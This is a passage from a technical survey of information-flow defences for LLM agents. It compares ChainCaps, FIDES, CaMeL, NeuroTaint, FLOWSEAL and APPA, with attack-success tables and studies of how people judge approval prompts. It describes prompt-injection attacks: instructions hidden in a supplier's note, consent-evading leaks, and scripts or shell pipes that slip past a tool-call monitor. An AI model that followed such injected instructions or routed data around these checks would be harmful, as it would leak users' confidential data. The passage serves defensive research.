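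Suppose the finance team may email a draft contract to its lawyers but may not upload it to a supplier's website, while a product drawing may go to the website but not to the lawyers. A single sensitivity scale can't enforce both rules. It lets the less sensitive document go anywhere the more sensitive one may, so any ranking of the two would allow at least one forbidden transfer.

With m destinations, there are 2^m possible sets of permissions, but a single scale can distinguish at most m + 1 of them, because each set must contain the next. For five destinations, that is 6 sets out of 32. Jiang and colleagues similarly note that a label system would need 2^m separate labels to cover every case, whereas a budget needs only m yes-or-no entries.

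This is an argument against a single scale, but many label systems can express more than a single scale can. Denning's unranked marks can express such permissions, and so can the lists of readers in FIDES and CaMeL, which also combine by intersection. A budget is another label of this kind, with destinations instead of people.

ChainCaps doesn't avoid the context problem either. It keeps one budget for the model's whole context. This budget shrinks with everything the model reads and applies to everything it writes afterwards, so an agent that has read the salaries can't then send the menu. Within one task, ChainCaps behaves much like a session label with more detailed permissions. Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced wrong blocks on a set of difficult harmless tasks from 45% to 20%.

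### What ChainCaps stopped and what it missed

Jiang and colleagues put ChainCaps between the agents and their MCP servers, so neither needed changing. They tested 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, three times each:

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
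| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

About 24 of 840 attack runs succeeded with ChainCaps on, judging from the percentages. Most of the successful attacks involved scripts, shell commands or injected instructions. An agent can write restricted data into a script and run it later, or use one shell command to read a file and pipe it to another program. ChainCaps receives only a request to run something. The Bash Executor posed the same problem for DSCC. The remedy in both cases is to set limits in the operating system or the network.

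Jiang and colleagues also compared ChainCaps with FIDES, but they used a stand-in for FIDES that put a single-scale label on each value. They replayed the logs of recorded attacks through the stand-in, and ChainCaps blocked far more of the attacks, for example 59.5% against 16.1% on the GPT-5.1 runs. They say this doesn't rank the complete systems. The stand-in lacked FIDES's lists of readers, which can express some of the permissions at issue. The comparison therefore supports the argument about single scales but reveals little about FIDES.

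A different test matters more for anyone thinking of using ChainCaps. Jiang and colleagues varied the quality of the tool policies, which they call manifests:

| Who wrote the policies | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| Authors with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Authors with no guidance | 27.3% | 50% |

These percentages are consistent with a test of only 11 attacks, of which 11, 10 and 3 were blocked, so the exact values shouldn't be given much weight. The pattern is still striking, because poor policies let most attacks through and also stopped half the legitimate work. A checklist recovered nearly all of the loss and takes very little effort to use. ChainCaps also includes a program that looks for common mistakes, such as a scope that covers everything.

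### Inferring influence from meaning

If a system could tell which inputs had really influenced an output, the agent could read the salaries and still post the menu. NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Ghost in the Agent*, tries to work this out from an agent's logs after the run. For each sensitive tool call, it looks for traces of earlier inputs in order of increasing cost:

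1. It checks for a unique code that it added to the input text.
2. It looks for shared wording.
3. It compares the meaning of the two texts, using numerical representations of sentences.
4. It repeats the comparison on small pieces of the input, in case one paragraph of a long page was responsible.
5. If it has found nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the input had been neutral.

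The last step covers inputs that change what the agent does without contributing any text, such as a web page that leads an agent to send a report but supplies none of the report's words. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of agent records, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly note that a tool's output can influence a decision without supporting it. NeuroTaint also saves its records with the agent's memories, so it can follow a value from one session to another.

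Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Ten of the 13 misses came from repeated paraphrasing or from text that the agent retrieved from memory much later. In the other three, the input had changed the agent's decision without leaving clear traces. Most false alarms occurred because the output was on the same topic as the source or stated a fact the model could have produced without it.

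NeuroTaint misses 6.5% of flows, which is respectable for an audit. It would be a weak basis for blocking, because an attacker who can paraphrase at will could target the cases it misses. The scenarios also didn't include attackers who adapted to the detector.

Cai and colleagues report that FIDES found only 108 of the flows and raised 106 false alarms. But their version of FIDES mostly checked whether a path existed from a known source tool to a known sensitive tool. The real system gives a model's output every label in the model's context, so paraphrasing alone couldn't remove those labels within a session.

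*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call while the agent works, and keeps only the labels of those inputs. On AgentDojo, it removed more label creep than any other method tested, and a rule against untrusted inputs blocked all 34 attack calls. With so few attacks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%.

### Why the check belongs outside the model

Many privacy defences instruct the agent to ask for consent before it shares anything. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, show that this fails when the agent doesn't recognise a request as sharing. In one attack, someone gives the agent a shared page with true and false entries about a patient and asks it to delete whatever doesn't match its records. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the remaining entries reveal which ones were true. In another, a colleague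 asks the agent to fill in its part of a joint document. Against detailed consent instructions, three such attacks leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items.

An alternative, FLOWSEAL, stores each sensitive record with its owner and the people allowed to receive it. Code outside the model logs which records the agent has read and intercepts every attempt to write or share. It allows attempts that go to trusted recipients and blocks those that go to forbidden ones. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model checks whether the proposed text reveals anything from the sensitive records. That model receives only the records and the proposed text, and it can output only "safe" or "blocked".

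The researchers removed parts of FLOWSEAL to see what each one did. "Leaks" is the share of sensitive items that leaked in the joint-document attack.

| Set-up | Leaks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Consent instructions only | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| FLOWSEAL | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| FLOWSEAL without the interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checker always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

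The interceptor matters because its check runs in code, so the agent can't decide to skip it. But the checker's verdict still comes from a language model, and without that verdict FLOWSEAL either blocks everything or leaks. It blocks everything partly because the simulated owners ignored every request for consent. An attacker may also influence the text that the checker reads. Shim and colleagues left prompt injection out of their study, so they didn't test whether that text could carry instructions to the checker.

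FLOWSEAL is also rather restrictive. In a variant where the owner was willing to agree, agents with FLOWSEAL made only 32.7% of the permitted disclosures, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences.

In both the published design of FIDES and Microsoft's release, ordinary code checks each call before it runs. Shim and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that FIDES leaves all its enforcement to the model.

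### Guarantees, effort and overhead

| System | What it guarantees | What people must supply | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | No direct flow that the policy forbids, if labels are correct | Labels for data sources and limits for tools | An extra model call to process hidden text |
| CaMeL | Tool results can't give the planner instructions; no proof covers its tracking of secrets | Sources and readers for data, and policies written as Python functions | Half the banking tasks lost with policies on |
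| ChainCaps | No visible flow gains a permission that one of its sources lacked, if policies are correct | Starting budgets for sources, plus the effects and output limits of tools | 0.13 milliseconds per call (median) |
| NeuroTaint | None; it found 187 of 200 flows after the event | Lists of source tools and sensitive tools | 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, after the run |
| FLOWSEAL | Every outward call gets a check, but the checker can be wrong | Sensitive records, with owners and permitted recipients | 37% more time per run |

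Value tracking also handles the planning-tool breach better than taint mode does. An organisation using FIDES could label salaries "user identity" and let the planning tool receive nothing above "private". With ChainCaps, it could leave the planner's shared folder out of the salary budget. The planning tool could then share a session with the salary database and work normally until the agent read the salaries. After that, ChainCaps would block every call that wrote to the shared folder, including calls unrelated to salaries, because the model's whole context takes on the salary budget. Microsoft's release would do much the same if the database counted as trusted. The published FIDES design would block only the calls that passed salary data to the planning tool, as long as the salaries stayed hidden in a variable.

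Each of these limits amounts to a clearance, so somebody still has to decide what the planning tool may receive. But the tool no longer needs approval for Confidential data merely because a database is in the same session, so reviewers can concentrate on the tools that have to handle that data.

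## Recovering blocked work: splitting sessions, releasing data and asking people

Some legitimate tasks need a flow that the rules forbid, however precise the labels are. For example, a finance team may have to send its board a summary of a salary file, which DSCC blocks in both modes. Splitting the task between sessions can sometimes avoid the forbidden flow. If it can't, someone has to authorise the flow.

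### Splitting a task into sessions

Schneider and colleagues advise operators to split very long chains into smaller ones and check out each one separately, which they say eases DSCC's limits on what an agent can do. Whether this is safe depends on which way data moves between the sessions.

Suppose an agent has to summarise a Confidential file and post the summary to Slack. DSCC refuses to put the File Reader and the Slack Notifier in one session, so the user splits the task:

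1. Session one has only the File Reader. The agent reads the file and writes the summary.
2. Session two has only the Slack Notifier. The user pastes the summary into the request, and the agent posts it.

DSCC accepts session one in both modes. Its verdict on session two depends on the initial classification, C₀:

C_eff = max(C₀, Public)

DSCC approves session two under the Public default, and the Confidential summary leaves the organisation. The runtime half doesn't detect this either, because it looks up the class only of items an agent opens, and the summary arrives as text in the request.

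The safe setting for C₀ is Confidential, the highest level session one reached. Clearance mode then rejects the Slack Notifier because its level is lower, and taint mode rejects it under the boundary rule. Splitting the task therefore achieves nothing at this setting, and it leaks the summary if C₀ is set low enough to allow the post.

C₀ also carries only the data class, not the flag that prohibits transmission. Suppose an organisation has lowered SC-7 to RESTRICT to make email usable. If session one opens a flagged Internal document and session two starts at Internal without the flag, the agent can email the text out. The new session has to inherit both the data class and the flag.

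Splitting does help when data moves only towards the more sensitive session. In the exchange-rate task from an earlier section, session one can use the HTTP Client to fetch the rate, and session two can use the File Reader and the Code Interpreter to convert the salary budget. Session two may start at Public because the rate is public. DSCC accepts both sessions in both modes, and no salary data reaches session one. The salaries must not influence whether the agent opens a posting session, because the post itself could then reveal something about them.

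A user who copies text by hand has little reason to set C₀ correctly. Software that passes results between sessions can set it automatically, as SPA does by storing labels with results.

*APPA* describes a way to split work inside one session. When an agent needs to read something that would restrict its later actions, it can start a child branch with a copy of the conversation so far. The child begins with the parent's label, because otherwise an agent that had read the salaries could post them from a new branch. Anything the child reads restricts only the child. If the parent discards the branch, the parent's label doesn't change. If it accepts ordinary text from the child, it takes on that text's label too. Emails or payments that the child has already sent can't be undone, so they stay in a log that all branches share.

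An agent using GPT-5.6 Luna with APPA completed 176 of 200 runs (88%) on 20 simulated office workflows. The completion rate fell to 56.5% without child branches and to 35.0% without the remedies that APPA suggests after a block. No attack succeeded in any of these set-ups. The workflows were designed to test recovery, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

### Authorising a single release

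When data such as the payroll summary has to move to a less sensitive place, somebody must declassify it. Untrusted data, such as a bank account number taken from an invoice, needs endorsement before an agent acts on it.

Permission to endorse data (mark it as trusted) should be separate from permission to release secret data. In the agent language that Garby and colleagues designed, endorsing a secret password makes it trusted but leaves it secret. Endorsement also has no effect if untrusted data determined whether the program reached that step, so a malicious web page can't cause its own content to be trusted.

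*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime system for agents, draws on a standard classification of release policies by what is released, who may release it, where and when. For the payroll summary, a complete permission might let the head of finance release a specific text, based on a specific version of the salary file, to the board's mailing list once. The agent could send the text to a supplier if the permission didn't specify the destination, or add names after the approval if it didn't specify the exact text.

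Whoever is responsible for the data should decide whether to release it, and the agent must not be able to approve its own requests. A valid signature proves who wrote a document but not that its contents are safe, so it isn't enough to endorse the document.

ChainCaps, which gives each value a list of permitted destinations, handles exceptions with signed single-use tokens. For the payroll summary, the process could run as follows:

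1. The agent tries to email the summary. The salary file's list doesn't include email, so ChainCaps blocks the call.
2. The head of finance approves the message, and the approval software issues a token. The token is bound to this request and to the summary's lineage, the record of the sources behind it.
3. The agent repeats the call with the token. ChainCaps checks the signature, the request and the lineage.
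4. If they all match, ChainCaps forwards the call, and the token can't be used again.

The check fails if the agent changes the recipient or if the summary now draws on another file. Jiang and colleagues tried 14 attacks designed specifically against ChainCaps, including attempts to abuse declassification, and ChainCaps blocked them all. Their proof that no value gains a permission covers only calls made without a token, so the safety of a call made with one depends on whether the decision to grant the token was sound.

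The tokens use HMAC-SHA256, which creates and checks signatures with the same secret key. Anyone who steals the key from the checking software can therefore approve any release. Public-key signatures would avoid this by using separate keys for signing and checking.

A release should also leave the session's label unchanged, because lowering it would release everything else the agent had read. In APPA, an approval applies to one exact call and doesn't change the label, so the next email needs its own approval. APPA also limits each approver, whether a person, a rule or another model, to a mandate written in advance, such as a list of permitted recipients.

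### Redaction and fixed-format outputs

An organisation can also release a reduced version of the data. In APPA, a registered program called a sanitiser removes sensitive details, and the organisation declares in advance which label the output gets. Nobody then has to approve every message, but this is safe only if the remaining data is harmless. Readers can still identify the chief executive in a salary table without names if one salary is ten times the others. Deletions can also reveal information. In the attack by Shim and colleagues, the entries left on a shared page revealed facts about a patient.

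Fixed formats limit how much an answer can carry. APPA's version accepts values such as yes or no, a number within set limits or a choice from a closed list, and it rejects free text. An answer with N possible values reveals at most log₂ N bits:

| Answer | Possible values | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of four severity levels | 4 | 2 bits |
| A whole number from 0 to 999,999 | 1,000,000 | About 20 bits |

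Twenty bits can encode someone's exact salary, so 20 yes-or-no answers can reveal it. A fixed format therefore prevents bulk leaks but doesn't protect small secrets, and the organisation also has to limit the number of answers. For this reason, APPA treats a correctly formatted answer as declassified only if a mandate authorises it. An attacker who controls the child branch can also make it give a false answer, such as reporting a serious fault as minor.

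*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) adds a check on the value itself. For example, a model may propose a file path, but trusted code converts it to standard form, checks it against policy and approves it for one named field. A well-formed path still fails if it is outside the permitted folder. The paper calls this code a declassifier, although its role here is closer to endorsement.

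Free text is harder to check with fixed rules. In Shim and colleagues' FLOWSEAL, a language model decides whether some messages may be sent. Agent libOS lets such a model veto a release or refer it to a person, but never authorise one. This restriction is safer because a model that wrongly judges a release safe can't override the other rules.

### Planning to need fewer approvals

When no rule settles the matter, the system can ask a person. Kolluri and colleagues measure how often an agent has to do this. For task i, let τᵢ be the agent's sequence of tool calls and v(τᵢ) the number of calls that need a person because they don't meet the policy. With n tasks:

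HITL load = the sum of v(τᵢ) over completed tasks

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes by itself.

The agent Prudentia is the version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies. Before opening a variable that hides untrusted data, the planner must explain why it needs the contents and which calls will follow. It can then ask the user to endorse the contents, or open them without asking if no consequential action will follow. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

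The previous section gave results for older models. With GPT-5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, the improvement was much larger:

| Agent | TCR@0 | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| One label for the whole context | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia needed about one approval for every 11 completed tasks. But the method depends on a capable planner. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals against 7.8 for FIDES, and it completed fewer tasks by itself. Prudentia also uses more computing. On the banking tasks with o4-mini, the average input rose from about 5,400 to 31,900 tokens (units of text), though most of these were cached and therefore cheaper.

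Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Prudentia needed no approvals and stopped every attack, while attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. But the user's task was always to post a comment or upvote a post, so Prudentia never had to read the untrusted text.

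An endorsement counts as one interaction in the HITL load, although it can be a much bigger decision than a single approval. If an attacker has hidden an eleventh job in the email, endorsing the email makes that job trusted too.

These figures are also of little use for judging confidentiality. The policy lets an outbound call proceed if the recipients may read the data or if the agent decided on the call in a trusted context. An agent that has read only trusted documents can therefore send a Confidential one to anybody without asking for approval. This is a reasonable defence against injected instructions, but it isn't enough for an organisation whose rules also bind its own staff. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out declassification because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation, and they prefer approval of individual calls. Approvals to release Confidential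 data would therefore add to the load they measured.

### How well people judge approval requests

Recent evidence suggests that people often don't stop harmful calls, although Kolluri and colleagues assume they would. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

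Anthropic was making the case for auto mode, and testers may be less careful in a test environment than with their own code. Still, the decline over a session is a bad sign for any system that relies on frequent prompts. In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Most of the prompts are probably harmless, and people may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they seem to give plans more thought.

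In a tool chain, an approval prompt may not show the danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the tool and the recipient are both permitted.

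They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's restriction. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
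| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. The final change may not have affected how often people approved forbidden requests, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden requests, and they were probably more alert than usual because half the requests were bad.

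The facts in the better prompts came from a record of each file's sources, which a run-time tracker already keeps. That record can also support an automatic block. In a separate test with two small models, such a block cut the number of runs with a harmful action from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 each, but each model completed four fewer harmless tasks. It makes sense to let software decide the clear cases and ask people only about the rest.

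Setting rules in advance reduces the number of questions but doesn't necessarily improve the answers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request. Another group, who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, blocked only 39.6%.

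The second group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions the system asked them about, compared with 40.3% in the group without rules. Perhaps setting rules had made them feel protected. The average number of prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9, but the time saved was small and uncertain. Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, because the later recruits all went into the group with rules.

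People also turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these, approval was automatic, and in 31 the prompt gave users too little information to judge the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, not trust. A system therefore shouldn't grant permanent permission based on past approvals.

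### Approving the tool or approving each use

Credentialing replaces these repeated decisions with one review. Suppose reviewing a planning tool for Confidential data takes eight hours, and a well-informed approval takes 33.2 seconds, as in the study by Hossain and colleagues. The review then takes as long as about 867 approvals. At 20 requests a day, it starts to save time after about 43 working days, provided the tool's code doesn't change and require another review.

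The mistakes people make when approving requests strengthen the case for a review. If about four of those 867 requests (one in 200) were harmful, people would approve one of them at the study's best rate, and two or three with the short prompt. A tool reviewer can make mistakes too, but has hours to look into one question and doesn't face a stream of prompts.

For a tool that an agent uses twice a year, asking a person each time takes less effort than credentialing the tool. Asking is also better when the answer depends on the content. For example, whether a payroll summary may go to the board depends on what the summary contains, while the planning tool's permission to store salary data stays the same from day to day. In DSCC, the boundary rule also prevents credentialing from settling the payroll question.
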